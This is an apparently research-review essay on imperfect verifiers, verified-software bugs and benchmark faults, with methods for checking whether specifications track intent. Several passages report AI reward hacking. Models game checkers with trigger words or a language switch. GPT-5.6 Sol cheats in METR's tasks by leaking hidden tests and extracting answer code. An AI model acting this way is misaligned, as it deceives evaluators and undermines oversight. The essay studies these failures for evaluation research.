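The direction of the main result is better supported than its size. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, training against the sufficiency checker always gave a lower true score than training against the exact checker. The gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller.

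The "exact" score is also exact only for the property its formula defines. When the researchers tested their models on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad its explanations cited nearly every feature and still got the highest score, 0.779. Models trained on the exact score got 0.740 and 0.745, although the margins of error overlapped. Anyone who wanted concise, accurate explanations would have preferred the lower-scoring models.

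### Random errors and errors a model can repeat

Other researchers have found that models can learn well from very unreliable checkers. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, the checker's verdicts were reversed for 40% of the questions. A Qwen model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. With all the verdicts right, it reached 75.9%.

In the simplest case, a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Suppose it wrongly accepts a share a of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share b of correct ones, and each accepted answer receives a reward of 1. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 1 − b and incorrect ones a, a difference of 1 − a − b. If both error rates are 15%, these averages are 0.85 and 0.15. The model's style and method don't affect them, so it can increase its average reward only by being right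 more often. The errors reduce the learning signal to 70% of normal, which mostly slows training. If a + b reaches 1, the signal vanishes, and above 1 training favours wrong answers.

Suppose instead that the checker accepts every correct answer and also any answer containing the word "python", which the model uses in 10% of its answers. At first, the checker accepts about 10% of wrong answers, fewer than the random checker does. But if the model is right 20% of the time, answers with the word receive a reward of 1 and the others average 0.2, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, the checker accepts every wrong answer, and correct answers no longer receive more reward than wrong ones.

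In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals. With an accurate checker, one model reached about 86% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the word was "Certainly" instead, accuracy levelled off at about 64%. These figures come from Gupta and Joshi's summary. In the "Certainly" run, the model put the word at the start of its answers and mostly did the arithmetic as before. In the "python" run, it wrote out code and then made up the result. The damage depended on how often the model initially used the accepted phrase and whether answers with that phrase tended to be right.

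A checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome of training poorly. With one checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below, training levelled off. Accepting only the answers on one side halved the range of wrong answers accepted but gave worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently. Another checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers, yet this only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Wrongful rejections teach the model to avoid whatever triggers them, and it can often do so while still solving the task.

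The tolerance for random errors has limits. Gupta and Joshi report that a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, and that flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points in another experiment. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives the peak unit-test scores from training with different error rates. The score was 0.892 when both kinds of error occurred 5% of the time and 0.851 at 40%. At 50%, the verdicts were effectively random and contained no information about which programs were right, but the score was still 0.781. Most of the score at the lower error rates therefore probably didn't come from the verdicts either. Because these are peak scores from runs that all used the same random seed, chance may explain some of the differences.

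MATH-500 has a similar problem. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, and researchers still disagree about why. The same model could reconstruct more than half of the test problems from their opening text, so it had probably seen them before. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. A good score on such a benchmark after training with noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from those rewards.

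### Wrong answers that many tasks accept

Zhang's test suites don't fit either pattern neatly. Their errors are repeatable, because the same wrong program passes every time, but the model didn't learn to exploit these errors. Li and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each problem, and varied how many problems shared a wrong answer.

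The network uses the same weights for all 64 problems. If the checker accepts a certain wrong answer on only one problem, training penalises that answer whenever the network gives it on the other 63, which also makes it less likely on the problem where it is accepted. If the checker accepts it on all 64, training never penalises it. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the figure was 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem and averaged 16% when the same one was accepted on every problem, although the second figure varied widely between runs. With larger training steps, the share of wrong answers in the second case rose by 60 percentage points. Using a separate copy of the network for each problem, so that training on one couldn't affect the others, removed the effect of sharing a wrong answer.

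This could explain why listing the trains spread but errors specific to one programming task did not, since listing the trains worked on every puzzle. The explanation only partly fits Zhang's experiments, however, where such errors declined in only one of the three models and stayed level in the other two. Li and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and haven't tested it on a full-sized language model.

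They also compared two ways to repair a checker that accepted both kinds of wrong answer. One repair removed the wrong answer that worked on every problem, and the other removed the same number of errors, each specific to one problem. After training, the first repair gave higher true accuracy, by 8 percentage points with small training steps and by 38 with larger ones. Neither the checker's reward, which stayed above 97% in every case, nor a count of the remaining errors would have shown which repair was better.

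## Failures found in verified software and in capability measurements

Experts wrote the specifications of the best-known verified systems by hand, and no model was trying to exploit them. Researchers still found faults in these systems, mostly where proved code depends on something unproved.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system stores copies of the same data on several computers so that the service keeps running if one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet and Verdi, which run identical copies of any program on several servers, and Chapar, a key-value store.

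The search took more than eight months. The researchers read the code and specifications, listed the assumptions behind each proof, and wrote tests for the ones that looked doubtful. They also built a fuzzer, a tool that subjects a program to unusual conditions. Theirs duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short, and returned spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, along with bugs known from unverified systems.

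| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | An assertion in a client program repeated the condition just above it, so it was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk |
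| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The shim-layer bugs are mostly modelling errors. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server reapply an old update and overwrite a newer one. In one test, a client could read a reply but not the request that had prompted it.

One of the 11 bugs was in code generated from a proved function. If a Verdi server recovered from a crash more than 500,000 requests behind the others, the leading server ran out of stack memory while listing the missing entries and crashed. The proof didn't cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this bug to the runtime environment, so the zero in the table means only that they found no mistakes in how the protocols work.

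Some of the tool bugs are clear checker errors. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output at the line that reported no errors, so it never read the next line, which reported that the prover had crashed. Whenever the prover crashed this way, the build tool would accept any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet did crash, because its libraries were for a different type of processor. In a similar bug, interrupting the verifier made it report success. Neither bug was in the part that does the logical reasoning.

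### Removing duplicate detection from IronFleet

Suppose a client sends a replicated counter a request to add 1. The counter goes from 5 to 6, but the network loses the reply. The client can't distinguish a lost reply from a lost request, so it resends the request. If the server executes it again, the counter reaches 7. Servers usually prevent this by numbering each client's requests and detecting repeats, so that each request takes effect exactly once.

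IronFleet's server recognised repeated requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. They then combined the server's specification with that of IronFleet's example counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter in any state.

IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification didn't guarantee exactly-once execution, but they disputed that this was a bug. They had known about the omission, and the program running on the server could remove duplicates itself. IronFleet aimed to prove linearizability, which roughly means that the copies of the server behave like a single server handling one request at a time, and the developers didn't think this included exactly-once execution. They added a comment to the code to make the limit clear.

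Their reply is reasonable for anyone who reads the comment. But Fonseca and colleagues point out that applications generally expect this kind of library to guarantee exactly-once execution, and they did not notice at first that the specification left this guarantee out. A programmer who relied on the certificate for it would have been wrong.

Both the original server and the altered one were certified, but only the original was correct. Training a model only to satisfy the verifier would not have favored the original.

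### CompCert and six systems written in Dafny

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its machine code preserves the meaning of the source program. The proof depends on a description of the processor. Silva and colleagues note that the description of PowerPC processors did not limit the width of an immediate field, the part of an instruction that holds a constant. A signed 16-bit field, for instance, can hold numbers only up to 32,767. Without a limit, the proof could cover an instruction containing the constant 40,000, which doesn't fit. Silva and colleagues class this as a specification bug, but it is also a modelling error, because the description was wrong about the processor, not about what a compiler should do.

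In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues tested the specifications of six open-source systems verified in Dafny. They found ten bugs, at least one in each system, that could let an incorrect program pass verification. The systems' developers confirmed all ten.

Five of the bugs left outputs partly or wholly unconstrained. In an encryption library from Amazon Web Services (AWS), encryption and decryption methods that always returned a single zero byte would have passed verification, though the library's actual code appeared to be correct. In a verified file server, two operations could have always returned an error and still met their specifications.

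Three more were in QBFT, a protocol for reaching agreement among computers when some may be malicious. The proof's model wrongly prevented the attacker from copying signatures out of certain messages and sending them on. It also wrongly let the attacker attach honest participants' signatures without having received them. The third bug was a related gap in the function that creates new blocks. The errors concealed each other. When the researchers fixed the first error, the safety proof failed, and they constructed a sequence of events that violated the safety property. Someone who had fixed only that error might have concluded that the protocol was broken.

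In these cases the proofs allowed for incorrect programs, but the programs developers had written were mostly correct in the respects the specifications missed. Goldweber and colleagues also cite a more serious case. In January 2022, Notional Finance found a vulnerability in a deployed and verified smart contract, a program that handles money on a blockchain. The vulnerability allowed someone to spend the same funds twice. Part of the specification was vacuous, which manual inspection had missed.

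### Bugs that verification eliminated

To see what the proofs had prevented, Fonseca and colleagues examined 555 confirmed bug reports filed over one year for four unverified distributed systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers attribute the absence of such bugs in the verified systems they studied to redundancy, since a proved component can violate a proved property only if a mistake in the code is matched by one in the specification or the verifier. This protection is weaker when one language model writes both the code and the specification.

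Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals. The unverified systems are larger and have many more features and users, and the researchers took those systems' bugs from existing reports instead of searching for new ones. The 12 protocol bugs were only about 2% of the sample. Around 70% were in storage and management tools, and a proof about the protocol would not have prevented those.

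Compilers allow a closer comparison because researchers can give them all the same source program. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years comparing compilers on randomly generated C programs. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed on valid programs and silently produced wrong code. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the study covered 11 compilers, and 11 of the bugs were in CompCert.

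The location of the bugs matters more than their number. A compiler's middle end, which sits between the part that reads the source and the part that writes machine code, does much of the optimisation. Yang and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), report that the middle-end bugs they found in all the other compilers were absent from CompCert. Regehr, who worked on the study, adds that they found no code-generation bugs in the version of CompCert that was current when they finished the paper. This is good evidence that the proof worked, because the same kind of test found middle-end bugs in the other compilers.

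Neither study settles whether a proof is the best use of a developer's time. In a mailing-list reply titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that the fair comparison is between verified systems and systems checked by other techniques using the same resources, which neither study makes.

Verification can also work at scale. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how AWS spent four years using Dafny to build a new authorisation engine, which decides who may do what and runs a billion times per second. AWS says it deployed the engine in 2024 without incident. The new engine had to behave like the old one, so engineers could compare the two, which probably made the specification easier to check than most. But matching the old engine would also preserve any mistakes it had.

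### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Developers also rely on measurements to certify what an AI model can do, and these measurements depend on a checker too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

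METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
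|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the four cases. Its 50% time horizon would therefore be below, above or about 16 hours, depending on how the evaluator scores the same behaviour.

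Counting the exploits as successes gives the model credit for wrong work. METR's standard rule counts them as failures, but a model that steals an answer might have been able to find it without cheating. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore understate the model's ability, although any cheating that METR missed would inflate the figure.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that this didn't change its conclusions.

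### Correct repairs that failed SWE-bench Verified

The software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from real projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and its repair must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

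They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests imported a function, "get_annotation", which wasn't in the problem description, so a repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

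These tests rejected correct work. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure. The audit found 82 faulty problems among the 138 it covered, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty. It did not cover the other 362.

The benchmark can also accept incorrect patches. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker, allowed to revise its attempts, found a patch that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled problems. With only one attempt, it succeeded on 18.4%. These rates measure how easily an attacker can find such a patch, not how often ordinary submissions are wrong.

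Models' exposure to the problems in training also distorts their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. A model that hadn't learned it could write a good fix and still fail the tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because improvements increasingly reflected how much of it the models had seen in training.

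### False and trivial theorems in Lean benchmarks

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program, the kernel, can check. Lean benchmarks contain problems translated from ordinary mathematics and measure how many of them a model can prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) audited five of these benchmarks, including the widely used miniF2F and ProofNet. Gupta and Joshi report that the audit produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven.

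Some faults make a formal statement impossible to prove. One Lean statement left out the condition that a space is finite-dimensional. The theorem is false without that condition, so even a model that understood the original problem perfectly would fail.

Other failures come from how Lean defines arithmetic. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean gives 3 − 5 the value 0 when both are natural numbers. The claim that (a − b) + b equals a, which is true in ordinary arithmetic, is then false for a = 3 and b = 5. The same rule can make a statement trivial. Proving that a² + b² − 2ab is never negative normally takes a little algebra, but it is immediate over Lean's natural numbers because none of them are negative. The audit found several cases in FormalMath and ProverBench where subtraction silently changed a problem's meaning.

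Unprovable statements in a benchmark lower a model's score, while trivial ones raise it. Loopholes in the evaluation software can also raise it, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends closing them with stricter software and patched versions of Lean. Only the loopholes are checker errors. In the other cases, the kernel checks attempted proofs correctly, but the benchmark contains the wrong statement.

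### No failure rate and no alignment certificate

People found these faults by looking for them, often where they expected trouble, so we can't tell from these cases how often certificates fail. All six systems in *IronSpec* had a faulty specification, but they weren't a random sample of verified software. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many bugs they missed. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would need a random sample of certified systems and a search method with a known chance of finding a fault.

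None of these cases involves a certificate of alignment, because no frontier model has one. The proofs covered properties such as data consistency, and the benchmarks measured capability. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR's tests focused on what the model could do.

METR found it reassuring that this misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, because OpenAI would probably also notice anything worse. METR would be more worried if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection. Ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't have in traditional pre-release tests.

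## Ways to test whether a certificate tracks intent

Every certified system passes the verifier, so counting certificates can't show whether the certificates still track intent. An evaluator needs a second measure of the same systems. Ulurmak and Kurban find the same need in research on benchmarks and reward models.

The second measure must be independent in two ways. The search for certified systems must not use its results, or the search will start to optimise that measure too. The measure must also come from a separate reading of the task, so the model that wrote the specification shouldn't also write the test cases.

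### Holding the certificate fixed while the search grows

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Freeze the specification, the verifier and the set of tasks.
2. Choose a second measure and keep its results away from the search.
3. Search for certified systems at several levels of effort, for example with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts per task, or after increasing amounts of training.
4. At each level, draw a random sample of the certified systems and record the share that fail the second measure.

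The experiments on train puzzles and access policies had this design, with automatic checkers in place of proofs.

A rising share of failures has two possible causes. Suppose there are 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. On an easy task, each attempt has a 50% chance of producing a correct program and a 1% chance of producing a wrong one that the verifier accepts. On a hard task, the chances are 0.1% and 1%. With one attempt per task, the verifier certifies about 52 programs, of which 2 (4%) are wrong. With up to 1,000 attempts per task, stopping when the verifier accepts a program, it certifies one for nearly every task, and about 93 of the 200 (46%) are wrong.

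In this example, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose only because the search reached harder tasks, not because it learned anything about the verifier. The share stayed at 2% for easy tasks and 91% for hard ones. A search that adapts to the verifier's feedback would also raise the share within each group, so researchers should compare the same tasks at every level. Of these two causes, a developer could address the first by refusing any certificate that took hundreds of attempts, but the second requires a better specification.

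The experiment needs about 140 certified systems at each level to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure share of 5% from one of 15% at the usual 5% significance level. A flat result can also hide a real increase. For example, if the true share of unintended systems rises from 10% to 25% while the share of them that the second measure catches falls from a half to a fifth, both samples will show 5%. The result is therefore only as reliable as the second measure, and the remaining methods are ways to build one.

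### Running the specification on known cases

A specification has no answer key, because only the user knows what the user wants, as Lahiri points out in *Intent Formalization* (2026). But people can often say what the right output is for a particular input. Lahiri uses such examples to calculate two scores, neither of which requires a finished program:

1. Collect inputs with their correct outputs.
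2. Check that the specification accepts every correct output. Lahiri calls this soundness.
3. Change each output to a wrong one, and measure how many of the wrong outputs the specification rejects. Lahiri calls this completeness.

(*VerusEval* uses the two words the other way round.)

One of Lahiri's examples is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It says that an element can be in the result only if it appears in both lists, and it forbids duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the correct output [2, 3] and rejects [2, 3, 9] and [2, 2, 3]. But it also accepts [2] and the empty list, because it doesn't require the result to include all the common elements. Replacing "only if" with "if and only if" fixes this. Across the evaluation, the automated scores exposed three wrong labels and two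 specifications with copying errors, all of which the human reviewers had missed.

Many specifications can't be run directly because they make claims about unlimited ranges of values. Post2Exe, one of the stricter checks that Vempaty and colleagues applied to VeriContest samples, translates the postcondition into a runnable program, but an error in the translation would make the verdict apply to the wrong condition. *VerusEval* avoids translation by having the Verus verifier prove that each case satisfies or violates the specification.

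*VerusEval* is also the largest comparison of these checks. It used five language models in four existing workflows to write specifications and proofs for 762 programming tasks, then evaluated 7,081 of the files that Verus accepted. It checked whether each specification was trivial, ran it on known cases, and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference specification. The known cases included invalid inputs, which a good precondition should exclude. Only 42.3% of the accepted files evaluated passed all three checks.

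The known cases exposed a fault in 23.6% of the accepted files. Another 67.1% passed every available case, but Verus could prove only 63.2% of those equivalent to the reference. Some of the rest may also be equivalent, since a failed proof attempt doesn't show that two specifications differ. Others had gaps that the cases missed. One specification, for a method that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. For the collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9]. Testing the specification with a wrong output of two elements would not reveal this gap, because the specification rejects that output for its length.

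The researchers also measured how much the cases miss by altering specifications that had passed every case and had a proof of equivalence. They made 943 altered versions, each stronger or weaker than the original in a known way, and the cases detected 81.8% of them. One undetected alteration deleted the requirement that a number N be positive. Every invalid input in the cases also broke another rule, that a list have exactly N elements, so the altered specification still rejected them all.

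The test cases detected none of the 72 alterations that made a postcondition stricter. A stricter postcondition may wrongly reject a valid answer, but the only correct outputs in the tests came from the reference program, and the altered specifications still accepted them. To find overly strict specifications, an evaluator therefore needs several correct outputs for each input, wherever the task allows more than one.

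### Altering the program to see what still verifies

DafnyCert, a tool by Silva and colleagues, determines whether a specification permits a program that behaves differently from the original, and it produces a certificate either way. Unlike running a specification on known cases, this doesn't require anyone to supply the right answers.

A certificate of strength works as follows:

1. DafnyCert writes a short method that calls the original method twice on the same input.
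2. The postcondition of this new method requires the two results to be equal.
3. Dafny tries to prove it. When Dafny reasons about a call, it uses only the called method's specification and ignores its code. The proof can therefore succeed only if the specification allows at most one output for each input.

If that proof fails, DafnyCert looks for a certificate of weakness:

1. It makes altered versions of the program. It may add 1 to a result, swap two elements of a list, or replace the whole method with one that returns default values.
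2. Dafny tries to verify each altered version against the unchanged specification.
3. DafnyCert runs the original and the accepted alterations on up to 200 valid inputs.
4. If an alteration gives a different output on any input, the altered program and that input form the certificate.

For the ladder method described at the start, the certificate consists of the program "return 0" and the single-rung input on which it returns 0 instead of 462. Anyone can verify both programs and run them on this input, so nobody has to trust the tool that found it.

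Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, and it certified 91.3% of them automatically. An AI agent wrote certificates for 336 of the remaining 340 methods, and the researchers completed the other four. The same validator checked all of them. In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak.

In a random sample of 491 methods from the benchmark VeriEquivBench, 431 specifications were weak. Of these, 296 were so weak that a program that only returned default values was enough to prove the weakness.

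The existing labels in VeriEquivBench came from prompting a language model to write one strong and one weak specification for each problem. These labels apply to whole files, so Silva and colleagues compared them with their own results only for files with a single method. Of the 359 specifications labelled strong in these files, 252 (70.2%) were weak. Human reviewers labelled the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, and marked 19 weak specifications as strong.

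The 70.2% figure doesn't measure how many specifications are wrong, because a weak specification can still match what the user wants. The repaired specification for common elements determines which elements the result contains but not their order, so it accepts both [2, 3] and [3, 2]. DafnyCert could certify it as weak by swapping two elements, but a user who doesn't care about order would accept either result. Silva and colleagues therefore treat a certificate of weakness as proof of a mistake only if the task has a single right answer. They don't report how many of the 252 tasks have only one.

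A strong specification can also be wrong. In one Dafny-Synthesis task, the reviewers had labelled the specification weak, but DafnyCert certified it as strong. The specification allowed exactly one output for each input, but that output wasn't the one the task described.

Even so, a certificate of strength makes a specification easier to test. A strong specification allows only the output that its verified program returns. If the program gives a wrong answer in an ordinary test, the specification is wrong too. A weak specification may allow wrong outputs that its program never produces, so tests of the program wouldn't reveal them.

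Failing to find an altered program that the verifier accepts is poor evidence that a specification is strong. For 21 weak specifications, Dafny rejected every altered program that DafnyCert tried, and only later work produced a counterexample. For another 107, DafnyCert couldn't find a valid input on which to run the programs. The method also doesn't cover programs whose output is partly random.

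### Comparing separate formalisations

Evaluators can also have two people or models formalise the same request separately, then check whether the results are equivalent. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this with the numerical eligibility criteria in 96 clinical-trial documents. One model, the specifier, turned each document into a formal condition, such as an age of at least 18 and a body mass index below 30. Another, the implementer, read the same document and wrote a method to decide who is eligible. Dafny then checked whether the method always gave the same answer as the condition.

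In an early version, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text. Dafny accepted 50 of 52 results on the first attempt. This agreement was worthless as evidence, because neither model had interpreted the document for itself. When each model had to read the text, agreement was much lower:

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | Contradiction | One model missed something |
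|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

With GPT-4.1-mini as both specifier and implementer, agreement fell from 78.6% for conditions with one to three numerical limits to 15.4% for those with eight or more. Some of the disagreement came from the study's design, because Maji told the specifier to read the text literally and the implementer to infer the clinical intent. A word such as "adults" might therefore give a limit in one reading and none in the other.

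Agreement could also hide an omission, because the implementer's method could use only the variables that the specifier had found. If the specifier overlooked a limit on body mass index, the implementer had no way to include it, and the two could still agree about age. This may help explain why agreement was much higher with the weaker model as specifier than with the weaker model as implementer. In one case the implementer wrote a method that called the specifier's condition instead of interpreting the document itself. Dafny accepted the method, but a separate audit of the code caught the problem.

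Maji had no known correct answers to compare with, so the study can't show how often agreement meant that both models were right. That rate depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each model's formalisation is wrong 20% of the time, and the errors are independent and spread evenly over ten possible misreadings, the two will agree 64.4% of the time and only 0.6% of those agreements will be wrong. If half of each model's errors instead come from wording that misleads both in the same way, they will agree more often, 81% of the time, but 12% of those agreements will be wrong.

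Models are likely to share a misreading when a request is ambiguous. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. Most models would keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4]. But a user who wanted to remove every number that occurs more than once would expect [1, 3, 4]. If ten models all chose the usual reading, their agreement would be no better evidence of what this user wants than a single model's answer.

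When formalisations disagree, at least one must differ from what the user intended, so disagreement is often more informative than agreement. In *VerusEval*, 11 accepted specifications from five models all disagreed with the reference specification for finding the smallest number in an array. They required the result to be an element of the array, which the reference had left out. After the researchers added this requirement, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to the reference. The researchers had selected 61 suspicious references for review, partly by looking for patterns like this, and found likely defects in 36. Because those 61 weren't a random sample, this result doesn't give a defect rate for the benchmark.

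### Asking people about certified cases

People can often judge a concrete case more reliably than a formula. The reviewers who called the common-elements specification strong missed what its formula left out, but they would presumably have noticed that an empty list was the wrong answer. An evaluator can therefore look for cases in which the certificate permits or requires a questionable output, and ask people about them. They should see each case without the system's answer, as in the study of altered digits, so that the answer doesn't influence them.

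For programs, a certificate of weakness already provides such a case by giving one input and two outputs that both satisfy the specification. A user who sees a ladder with one rung at height 463 can tell immediately that 0 extra rungs is wrong. If the two outputs were [2, 3] and [3, 2], the user might accept both, and the specification could stay as it is.

With TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, users answer similar questions while a model is writing code. The model generates several candidate programs, and TiCoder searches for inputs on which their outputs differ. It shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output, and the user answers yes, no or undefined. For example, a user who wants the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] might reject [2, 2], which eliminates every program that keeps duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written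 code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

That study was small and used short benchmark problems. TiCoder users are also asked about a case only when the candidate programs disagree, so they won't be asked about a misreading built into all of them. People can judge a handwritten digit or a short list at a glance, but few could judge whether a plan for a power grid is safe.

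Testing cases that look suspicious is a good way to find faults, but unlike testing a random sample, it doesn't provide an estimate of how common those faults are.

### Sampling many requirements

Someone who can't write one specification covering all the intended behaviour may be able to write hundreds of narrow ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore propose testing a system on randomly drawn requirements, each with its own limit on acceptable loss. For a driving system, one requirement might cover full stops at stop signs and another might cover collisions in rare hazards.

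Their theorem extends the earlier estimate of about 300 draws to cases in which the examples may fail to reveal a violation. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1, and the evaluator wants 95% confidence that the system exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on at most 1% of the requirements. The calculation has three steps:

1. With k examples, a system that exceeds a limit by more than 0.1 still passes that requirement with a probability of at most e^(−2k × 0.1²). For k = 35, this is just under a half.
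2. If the system violates more than 1% of the requirements this badly, each random draw therefore has a chance of at least 0.5% of exposing a violation.
3. The chance that it passes 600 draws is at most 0.995^600, or about 5%.

The evaluator needs 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in all. The size and design of the system don't affect these numbers. As with any audit sample, the developer must finish the system before the evaluator draws the examples, and any later change to the system requires a new sample.

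Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also define a misalignment gap, which compares the system's violations on the whole population of requirements with its violations on those used in training. A large gap means that success in training overstates how well the system meets the rest. A system that fails equally on both has no gap, so a gap of zero doesn't show that the system meets the requirements. Measuring the gap takes many more requirements than the pass/fail test. With their simplest method, an estimate within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 14,000 fresh requirements. They prove that in the worst case any method needs four times as many requirements to halve the error.

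Hardly anyone could write 14,000 requirements by hand, so they suggest using an AI agent to generate them. They acknowledge that the agent and the system under test may have the same blind spots, and that a large collection may consist mostly of near-duplicates. For example, the assistant that frightened a patient into taking a useful drug by lying about test results could pass all 600 draws if the agent never generated a requirement about honesty. The statistics would still be valid for the generated requirements, even though those requirements did not represent what people intended.

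An evaluator can roughly estimate how many requirements are missing by having a second team write requirements separately. Suppose the first team writes 100, the second writes 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's requirements, which suggests that it found about half of all requirements, so the total is around 200. The teams have 140 between them and are probably missing about 60. Biologists use the same method to count animals. It assumes that the teams overlook requirements independently, so if both tend to forget honesty, the estimate will be too low.

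### The regress objection

Each of these methods replaces one proxy with another. A test suite, a second formalisation and a panel of judges can all differ from what the designers want. If a specification needs a test, the test seems to need one too, and so on without end.

The objection is right that no method gives direct access to intent, but an imperfect method can still find faults in a specification if it goes wrong in different places. On Dafny-Synthesis, DafnyCert exposed 19 specifications that allowed several outputs, although human reviewers had called them strong. The reviewers had correctly doubted another specification that was strong but wrong, a fault DafnyCert missed.

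The reply depends on the measures being independent. *VerusEval* used the same reference specifications to label its known cases and to judge equivalence, so it doesn't count agreement between these two checks as independent confirmation. A tenth check based on the same reference would not detect errors in that reference.

Evaluators can test directly whether checking methods are independent by planting faults. They can remove a requirement from a good specification, as *VerusEval* did with its altered versions, and record which methods detect the omission. If two methods miss the same faults, the second adds little. Evaluators don't need another method to find the faults because they know where they planted them. However, planted faults may not resemble natural ones, and evaluators can't plant kinds of faults that nobody has thought of.

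### Which errors each method can find

These methods mostly look for specification errors. They reveal modelling errors only when the test cases come from the environment where the system will run, because a test inside the model repeats the model's assumptions. Any method that runs the system also depends on the system not detecting that it is being tested.

| Method | Specification error | Modelling error | Checker error |
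|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed certificate, growing search | Yes, if the second measure detects it | Only if the second measure uses real conditions | Yes, but without separating it from other errors |
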